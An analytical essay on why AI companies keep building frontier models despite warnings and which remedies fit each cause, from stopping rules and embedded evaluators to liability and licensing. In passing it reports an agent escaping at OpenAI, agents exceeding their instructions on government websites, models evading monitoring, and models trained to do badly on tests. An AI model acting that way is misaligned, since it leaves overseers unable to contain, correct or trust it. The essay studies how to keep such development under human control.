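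Publicity may have influenced the timing of the halt. OpenAI knew about the escaped agent on 20 September, but Condon reports that the halt came hours after the company disclosed other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. In Kanodia's model, managers continue because stopping would reveal a mistake. OpenAI's mistakes were already public, and continuing might have looked worse than stopping. OpenAI could also have needed the five days before the halt to investigate, so the order of events doesn't prove that publicity played a part.

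The risk of losing more staff gave the company another reason to stop. Several senior people who had worked on safety had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, speaking as an outsider, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause. For a company that competes for a small number of experts, losing them is a future cost of carrying on, so commercial incentives don't all favour speed.

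### What happened when a rival slowed

In late July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. OpenAI then paused twice on its own. The two pauses totaled at most 25 days, which is short compared with a lead of even two or three months, and much of its other work continued. Companies can evidently pause briefly and partially despite competition, but this doesn't establish whether one could risk pausing for a year.

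In a proposal for common limits on AI at the end of November, OpenAI described its pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). That may well be true, but OpenAI has an interest in saying so because it is asking for rules that would bind its rivals.

Anthropic did not join the first pause. It had stated its position four days before OpenAI announced the pause, and the two weeks may already have ended by the time of the announcement. Anthropic's failure to stop is therefore only weak evidence that it had reasons to continue besides OpenAI. But it did give a different reason, that its safeguards were good enough. A rival's pause would not resolve that disagreement about the risk.

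The endorsements of 12 September look like a better test, since each leader then knew that the other three favoured a slower pace. In the assurance game, a believable promise from a rival should be enough to make a developer slow down. Yet Anthropic released its strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, eight weeks later. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, gave it a record score of 174 in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), five points above GPT-6 Astra. That gain took about two months, but would have taken more than four at the index's earlier rate of about 14 points a year.

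Those releases do not prove that the promises were empty. Anthropic did delay some training, as Lotz reported. Both companies had probably begun work on their November models before September, so slower training in the autumn would show up in the models of 2027. Those models will be better evidence, though they still won't show how fast the companies would have gone otherwise.

The leaders had also not promised much. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training". The only step Anthropic took by itself in September was to commit to embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to the company. They can check whether it is keeping a promise to slow down, but they do not themselves slow it. Amodei added that some kinds of agreement between competitors are legally difficult without government support, and later that month President Trump said that the United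 States would not be "putting on brakes". No company therefore had to accept or refuse a binding joint pause, a choice that would show whether developers carry on because of rivalry or because of the other causes.

The companies also could not easily monitor one another. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. For those three weeks, a rival that relied on public statements would have thought OpenAI was still paused. Delays like this make cooperation fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

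### A dare and a promise

Late on 12 September David Sacks, a former Trump official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down before any government made them, Berkowitz reports. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape rules in their own favour. He said the appeals might instead be an election-season stunt.

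The dare to slow down alone is a fair test only when a company accepts it. A company that does so, at a real sacrifice, gives good evidence that it means what it says. A company that doesn't may be cynical, or it may sincerely want a joint slowdown and fear being the only one to slow. Suppose a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that a sincere company would slow down alone 30% of the time and a cynical one 5%. If it slows down, the chance that it is sincere rises from 50% to 86%. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 42%, so Sacks was wrong to say that we would know.

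The companies' response was mixed. OpenAI stopped eight days later, but it did so because of an accident. Anthropic's delay is closer to what Sacks asked for. Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, a persistent critic, agrees that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions.

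Amodei made a larger promise in the second essay. He believes AI can be built safely, and "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Taken literally, this means Anthropic would stop however much it had spent and whatever China did, which would rule out both sunk-cost bias and the argument from rivals.

But the condition is very hard to meet, because Anthropic could think a disaster quite likely and still believe that somebody could, with enough care, build AI safely. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is compatible with Amodei's belief. In case A, a 4% chance of $100 billion in damage was enough to make finishing the model wrong for society. Hubinger's figure is for AI as a whole rather than one company's next model, but the harm would be far greater. A company that waits until it considers safety impossible will carry on long after the public would want it to stop.

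The promise also depends on how solvable Anthropic believes AI's problems are, and past investment could influence that belief. If people who have worked on AI for twelve years are too optimistic, they may never reach the point at which they said they would stop. OpenAI's policy on Astra was more useful because it named a capability that tests could detect. Amodei could strengthen the promise by naming a result that would change Anthropic's mind and letting someone else decide whether it had occurred.

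### Caution, retreat or advantage

The simplest reading of the calls for a slowdown is that the companies were frightened. The pauses and OpenAI's treatment of Astra support this reading. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the August pause a positive sign and argued that pacing means allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. By this standard, a two-week pause is too short only if the work needed longer, and outsiders can't yet tell whether it did.

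EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), first published in The Conversation, offers a less flattering explanation. It suggests that a safety pause would let overstretched labs concentrate on profits, and would give them a convenient excuse if their models had stopped improving. The second suggestion now looks unlikely. Models kept improving through November, and according to Axios, OpenAI had revealed four days before Amodei's essay that an unreleased system had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The first suggestion is more plausible, since a company with an operating loss has reason to spend less on research. But it might lose customers unless its rivals did the same.

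Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, accuses the companies of using unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and to gain influence over regulation. Large companies can afford expensive safety rules more easily than small ones. The accusation fits OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposed mandatory outside audits better than it fits Amodei's second essay, in which he argues that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company seeking rules that suit it would be more likely to oppose both. However, Amodei can support such laws in an essay without their ever passing.

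These motives can coexist. A chief executive may be frightened, short of money and pleased that the remedy would hurt competitors. The motive that matters for policy is the one that would change what the company does when caution stops being profitable. The events of 2026 haven't yet forced any company to choose between caution and profit.

### The charge of sunk-cost thinking

Explicit accusations of sunk-cost thinking seem rare. One example is *On AI*, a pseudonymous blog post (@ramiels.me, 2025), which asks whether the stock market, after nearly a trillion dollars of investment, is caught in "the world’s worst case of sunk-cost fallacy". The post is about whether investors will get their money back, and was published in November 2025, well before the warnings of the following summer.

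Its evidence is the size of the bill, which shows that S is large but doesn't measure λ, the weight anyone gives to S. Investors who expected high profits would have spent just as much. Anthropic's revenue has grown about twelvefold in a year, so at least some of the money is going to a business whose sales are rising fast. Those sales may never cover what the industry has spent, but as case A showed, a project can be a bad investment overall and still be worth finishing.

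The EconoTimes article comes close to the same charge when it says that the labs have spent enormous amounts on their existing models, "which must be repaid". Much of that money came from shareholders, and a company doesn't have to repay shareholders as it would a bank. Any loans fall due whether or not the company trains another model. But the article gives this spending as a reason for the labs to slow down and earn money from the models they have. Past spending explains little about the labs' pace if it can explain both racing and slowing down.

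None of this rules out sunk-cost bias at the companies. Guenzel found the bias among chief executives by comparing acquisitions that chance had made more or less expensive, and nobody has made such a comparison for AI models. OpenAI's records might allow one, though only OpenAI could supply the dates. In August it moved its research jobs to more secure systems one at a time, starting with safety work, and many had to wait. Guenzel and Liu used similar delays, caused by crowded hospitals, to show that drug companies are reluctant to drop late projects. If some of OpenAI's projects waited longer purely because of the queue, and managers later kept those more often than equally promising ones that had moved early, the managers would probably be giving weight to the lost time.

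## Matching the intervention to the cause

If OpenAI's records showed that its managers favour delayed projects, its board would know to correct that bias. The same correction would do nothing at a company that continues because it expects a profit. In case B, where finishing the model loses more than cancelling it, removing the bias is enough to stop the project. In case A, where finishing gains 3 billion dollars and cancelling loses 1 billion, an unbiased board would still finish the model.

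To stop the company in case A, a remedy has to lower the value of continuing, relative to stopping, by more than 4 billion dollars. Waiving the exit cost narrows the difference by only 1 billion. Making the company bear the whole expected harm of 10 billion is more than enough, since continuing is then worth −7 billion and stopping −1 billion. Making it bear just over 40% of the harm would be sufficient.

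| Why the developer continues | Remedy that fits | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk-cost bias | Stopping rule fixed in advance, new decision-maker, outside reviewer | The weight on past spending (λ) |
| Reputation | Disclosure, credit for stopping | What a manager loses by admitting a mistake |
| Exit cost | Contracts that suspend payment during a safety halt | E |
| Rivals | Joint limits that each side can check | The chance that the rival stops too (p) |
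| Harm to others | Liability, legal limits, licences | Who pays, or whether the company may choose |

### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several remedies for escalation. Participants backed one of two products, learned that it had done badly, and then divided more money between the two. They put less into the failing product if they had set minimum targets beforehand, if a bad result threatened them less, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than its outcome.

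In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) simulated a product launch and found that better information did little to reduce people's commitment to a failing product. Setting a stopping rule in advance helped, as did giving the decision to someone new. This suggests that a more alarming safety report may not be enough by itself to change an AI developer's course.

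For the unfinished AI model, the rule would be to stop if its expected value falls below R − E, the remaining cost minus the exit cost. Under this rule, the board would cancel case B and continue case A. The threshold drops from 6 billion dollars to 1 billion as the work proceeds, so the rule needs a figure for each stage. A board that kept using the initial 6 billion would wrongly cancel case A.

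The rule fails if the people it binds also make the forecast, since past spending can inflate their estimate. An outsider should therefore make the forecast. Someone other than the developer should also control the rule, because a company can rewrite its own policy after seeing a result it dislikes.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, contains part of such a rule. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons may no longer hold. If it published those conditions before training began, outsiders could check whether it stopped when one of them occurred.

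Replacing the decision-maker is a blunter remedy. Guenzel found that the effect of an inflated purchase price roughly halved once the chief executive who had paid it left. If a successor at the AI developer likewise had half the bias, they would cancel the model in case B only if their predecessor's λ was below 1/6. Successors also know less about the project, and may cancel a good one to make their predecessor look bad.

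Outside reviewers leave the manager in place. For *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, Keil and Robey (1999) interviewed auditors about software projects that had escalated and were eventually turned around or abandoned. Senior managers, internal auditors and external consultants were among those who prompted the change. Because the study looked at projects where somebody acted, it can't tell us how often an auditor's warning was ignored.

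These studies are old, and none involved a product that could injure the public. But the remedies are inexpensive, and a correctly set stopping rule does almost no harm to an unbiased company.

### Credit for stopping

The experiment by Berg and colleagues suggests that a manager who continues a project in order to hide a mistake has no reason to do so once others know about the mistake. Disclosure is therefore the natural remedy, as long as the information reaches the people who will judge the manager.

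Embedded evaluators could supply it. Under Amodei's plan, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and Altman said that OpenAI would admit them too (Huamani and Chan, 2026, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Their duties include reporting incidents and examining both a company's finished models and how it trains them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them, and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

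An early example suggests that outsiders can learn something useful this way. Anthropic invited the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) to review its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Rivals and regulators could not have measured that pace themselves, but the estimate revealed nothing embarrassing about any particular manager.

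Karpf doubts that evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that will eventually apply for one, and an evaluator earning the same amount will depend on whoever pays it. Bank supervisors work inside banks, but only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told Huamani and Chan that auditing remains "company-controlled" until the companies make firm public commitments.

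This is a good objection to evaluators whom the company chooses, pays and can dismiss. A regulator could instead appoint them, pay them from a levy on all developers, and bar them for some years from working for any company they have inspected. They would also need the right to publish, because if they report only to the head of research, the person with the most to hide can keep their findings secret.

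Paying managers to stop can help in cases where disclosure can't. In case B, a manager who owns a thousandth of the shares gains $500,000 by stopping, but hiding the mistake is worth $600,000 to $750,000. A bonus of slightly more than $250,000 for a halt that an outside reviewer upholds would make stopping the better choice for the manager and save the company $500 million. The bonus wouldn't tempt the same manager to stop in case A, where stopping would cost the manager $4 million as a shareholder. The reviewer would still have to watch for people who start hopeless projects to collect the bonus for cancelling them.

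Investors can also give credit for caution. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026) adds that technology shares were recovering and that Anthropic had just entered indexes of large companies, so it is unclear how much of the rise, if any, was a reward for caution. Still, the announcement didn't cause the fall in share price that a chief executive might have feared.

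### Contracts that allow a halt

Waiving the exit cost changes the developer's decision only if the finished model would be worth between 1 and 2 billion dollars. Suppose the warning had cut its value to 1.5 billion. An unbiased developer would finish, because it would lose 0.5 billion by finishing and 1 billion by cancelling. If the exit cost were waived, it would stop. The developer should stop if the value is below 1 billion and finish if it is above 2 billion, whether or not the exit cost is waived.

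A developer could ask its suppliers for a clause that suspends payment during a safety halt. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the year after September 2026, or about $5.8 billion a month. If all its contracts had such a clause, a three-month halt would let it defer about $17 billion. Much of that money is currently due whether or not Anthropic halts, so the clause would make halting financially attractive rather than just remove a penalty for it.

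A company that had ordered too many processors could claim a safety problem to suspend its payments whenever demand fell. The suspension should therefore begin only when a regulator orders the halt or an independent evaluator confirms the reason for it, and the company should pay later with interest. Suppliers would charge for the risk, and would probably refuse if a halt could last indefinitely. Developers should negotiate the right to suspend payments before signing, because they would have to buy it back once they were committed to a multi-year contract without it.

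### Promises that depend on rivals

A company that would stop if its rival did needs a way for both to stop together, such as a conditional commitment. Suppose each of two companies can sign a pledge to pause if the other signs too. If only one signs, both carry on and get 1 each, as they would have anyway. If both sign, they get 3 each. Signing can't leave a company worse off, even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a company that refuses to sign can no longer get the payoff of 4 for continuing while its rival pauses. A company could still get 4 by signing and then cheating, so the pledge depends on each company being able to check that the other has paused.

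Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a version of this on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for continuing to build smarter AI but placing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, a rival would learn very little from a company's decision to sign.

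OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives a probability of one in eight to the word that comes next, its perplexity is 8. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. The proposal concerns the loss after pretraining, when a model has been trained on a vast amount of text but has not yet gone through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards.

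Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and published Anthropic's own loss figures in return, but he sees three drawbacks in a limit based on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises them in Chinese.

The first is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also thinks a developer could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, at almost no cost. Companies restricted in pretraining would also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more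 likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in which measure the industry adopts, but the figures for OpenAI's models are hard to dispute. Laws that use computing power as the measure have the same problem. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, pretraining took 90–99% of the computing used in training when the European Union drafted its AI Act, and a growing share of progress now comes from later stages. A developer that can improve its models without affecting the agreed measurement can break its promise and continue in secret.

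Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The last two are more closely related to the danger the limits are meant to address. But they are harder to measure, and a company might train its models to do badly on the tests.

Competition law complicates any such agreement, because rivals who agree to hold back a product may be breaking it. Amodei wants government support for this reason. Altman said publicly that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption before addressing safety, and Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, opposes exemptions because they would let a few powerful companies in one country write the rules. Altman's point holds for steps a company takes alone, such as admitting evaluators or delaying a model. An agreement on how fast everyone may go might need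 an exemption, but a government could address Gomez's concern by setting that limit itself after hearing from all developers, including Cohere. The companies would then not need an agreement among themselves.

So far, international efforts have mostly produced ways for countries to talk. Amodei applauds the White House for taking steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack, and regular use might build some trust, but it wouldn't let either country check whether the other has stopped training.

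Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, promising outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The agreement sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, so it can do little to reassure a developer worried about any of those four.

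In his September essay, Amodei ranked possible agreements with China from easiest to hardest: a ban on narrow and plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a limit on the overall rate of progress. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage, and compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. But missiles are much easier to count than improvements to a model inside a data centre. The easier agreements would still be worth having, though a ban on using AI to make biological weapons would not help a company that continues because it fears being overtaken.

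### What the companies' own policies allow

OpenAI and Anthropic have both made their safety requirements depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then be adding little to the risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation. Both companies have since been revising these policies.

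Escape clauses address only the problem of rivals. They reduce what a careful company loses when another is careless, which may make it more willing to adopt strict rules. But an escape clause releases a developer from its rules when a rival fails to show restraint, whereas a conditional pledge commits it to pause when a rival does. If every developer has an escape clause, a single company's lapse can release them all. A biased developer could also use a rival's lapse as an excuse to finish a model it should have abandoned anyway.

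The newer *Frontier Governance Framework* states a simpler rule for release. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. The rule makes no exception for what rivals do, but it lets OpenAI decide what level of risk is acceptable. A company under pressure could relax that judgement without invoking any clause.

### Making the company bear the harm

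None of this would change the decision of a developer like the one in case A, which has a good commercial reason to continue and whose model mainly endangers others. Liability would make it count that danger. If the company can pay at most L billion for a disaster that has a 10% chance of happening, its expected bill is 0.1L billion, which exceeds the gap of 4 billion only if L is above 40. A company with less to lose would finish the model, and if the disaster happened, it would go bankrupt and leave most of the victims unpaid. Compulsory insurance could make the company pay for the risk in advance, if any insurer would cover so large a loss.

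The effect of liability also depends on the legal standard. Amodei supports liability for carelessness and, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, says that obeying AI legislation should be no defence. Under that standard, a developer that took every reasonable precaution and still faced a 10% chance of disaster might owe nothing, and case A would go ahead. Under strict liability, a company pays however careful it was, so the developer would have to account for the whole risk. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability can't ensure safety on its own, and it can't deter a disaster that leaves no one alive to sue.

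A legal limit doesn't depend on the company's ability to pay. Amodei proposes a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days after each new frontier model is trained, during which the developer couldn't use it to build more capable successors, though safety work could continue. If each model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four successive models a year, however fast the research becomes.

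Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which allows 26 links a year. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter period to pressure on developers from investors and the race. The gap between the two figures is roughly what one would expect from a company that would accept a tighter limit if its rivals had to as well. A company that wanted credit for a token gesture would do the same, though Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work.

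Licensing goes further. Amodei's proposed law would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. Some developers might break it. In Case A, finishing the project is worth 4 billion dollars more than cancelling it, so if the authorities caught only half of violations, the penalty would have to exceed 8 billion. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of detection to 90%, a penalty of about 4.5 billion would be enough. Inspection and punishment can partly replace each other, so governments that find billion-dollar fines politically difficult should invest more in inspection.

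On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

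An order of this kind would stop a developer whatever its motive. It would bind five large competitors at once, so none of them could object that the other four would carry on. But it wouldn't bind Chinese developers, and a law about unfair business practices seems an odd basis for deciding how capable AI should become. Also, if lawsuits use the leaders' warnings against them, company lawyers will advise executives to say less about the danger, and the public will lose some of the information that made the case possible.

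### Treating the wrong cause

Suppose a developer in the assurance game continues because it underestimates the chance that its rival will pause. A consultant can teach its executives to ignore past spending, but that won't change the estimate, which isn't based on past spending. The course costs little, but it does harm if the board or a regulator concludes that the problem has been dealt with and stops looking for a way to reassure each company that the other will pause.

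The opposite mistake can waste years. Suppose case B continues because one proud chief executive championed the model and can't bear to write it off. Governments that blame the race might spend two years negotiating a treaty, and perhaps offer concessions on chip exports to get it. The developer would finish the model long before they signed. Even with a treaty in force, the chief executive could find fault with the inspections and carry on. The board could have ended the project much sooner by bringing in an outside forecast and giving someone else the decision.

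It makes sense to try the quick remedies first, while slower negotiations go on. A board can write a stopping rule in a few weeks, and if the project passes one written in good faith, pride is probably not the main problem. But one cause can hide the effect of removing another, so a remedy that fails alone may still be needed in combination.

### Rules that suit the companies

Many of these measures come from the companies they would restrain, which is a reason for suspicion. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that Anthropic would revise any part that hindered it. The plan would have the government require the testing that Anthropic already does, so rivals would bear most of the new costs. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes sceptics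 who regard the company's warnings as business strategy. It also reports that Anthropic planned to convene governments, researchers and rival companies to work out whether a coordinated slowdown was possible. As the organiser, Anthropic would have some influence over the agenda.

David Sacks made a more specific complaint, arguing that Anthropic's proposed rules could cover smaller developers because they apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetic operations. Radar Digital notes that, under the framework Anthropic published in June, a company must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That answers the complaint for start-ups, but a mid-sized competitor just above the thresholds would still find compliance harder than Anthropic does.

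A rule can benefit the company that proposes it and still be good. A more useful test is whether the rule would ever have stopped that company. Compulsory testing that Anthropic already carries out would not have stopped Anthropic, so Karpf is right about that. A mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days would slow it far more than its own 14-day wait does. The November essay, which appeared after Karpf wrote, also calls for testing by government agencies or organisations they license, which a company that wanted to regulate itself would be unlikely to request.

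Karpf's deeper worry, about who decides, still applies despite these details. Companies know more than anyone about their models, so they should give evidence, but they shouldn't set the thresholds, choose the inspectors or hold a veto over changes. Governments also don't need to wait for the companies' proposals. Lina Khan, whom Karpf cites, has argued that the Federal Trade Commission could already do much more to hold the industry liable for the harm its products cause.

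### When nobody knows the cause

Regulators will seldom know why a company is continuing, and the company may not know either, but some measures work whatever the reason. An outside body with the power to halt a project doesn't need to correct the developer's reasoning, because the developer no longer makes the final decision. Such a body has no past spending to justify and no share in the profits, and it can consider the harm to others that the company leaves out. It would stop case B whether the cause was bias, pride or a manager's concern for their career, and it would stop case A as well.

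The power would work best if permission to train expired at each stage. This would shift the burden of proof from those who want training to stop to the developer who wants to continue. Ambiguous evidence, which helps failing projects continue, would then count against further training. OpenAI's proposal that companies produce a safety case before each large training run is a step in this direction, but a company that approves its own safety case still decides whether to continue.

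Halting safe projects has a cost, so the body would have to be reasonably accurate. Suppose 100 projects have the same commercial prospects as case A. Ten carry a 10% chance of doing $100 billion in damage, and the other 90 carry no such risk. Leaving aside benefits to users, stopping a dangerous project saves society $6 billion on average, and stopping a safe one costs $4 billion. A body that halted nine of the ten dangerous projects and 5% of the safe ones would save $54 billion and lose $18 billion. It would do more harm than good only if it halted more than 15% of the safe ones. Temporary halts would reduce the cost of its mistakes, since a developer could resume once it had answered the concern.

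The body could have some of the same failings as the companies. Officials who had approved a project might hesitate to stop it later because that would mean admitting a mistake, so different people should handle each renewal. Officials might also become too cautious, because the public blames them for disasters and rarely notices when a useful product arrives late. They would need good tests of what a model can do, which Tabassi says still require investment. They would also need the government's backing, but the Trump administration prefers light regulation.

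They couldn't halt a developer in another country either. If American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, as Amodei estimates, a body that could halt all the American companies for three months would leave most of that lead intact. For a halt much longer than the lead, it would need a foreign counterpart with the same power, and a way for each to verify that the other was using it.
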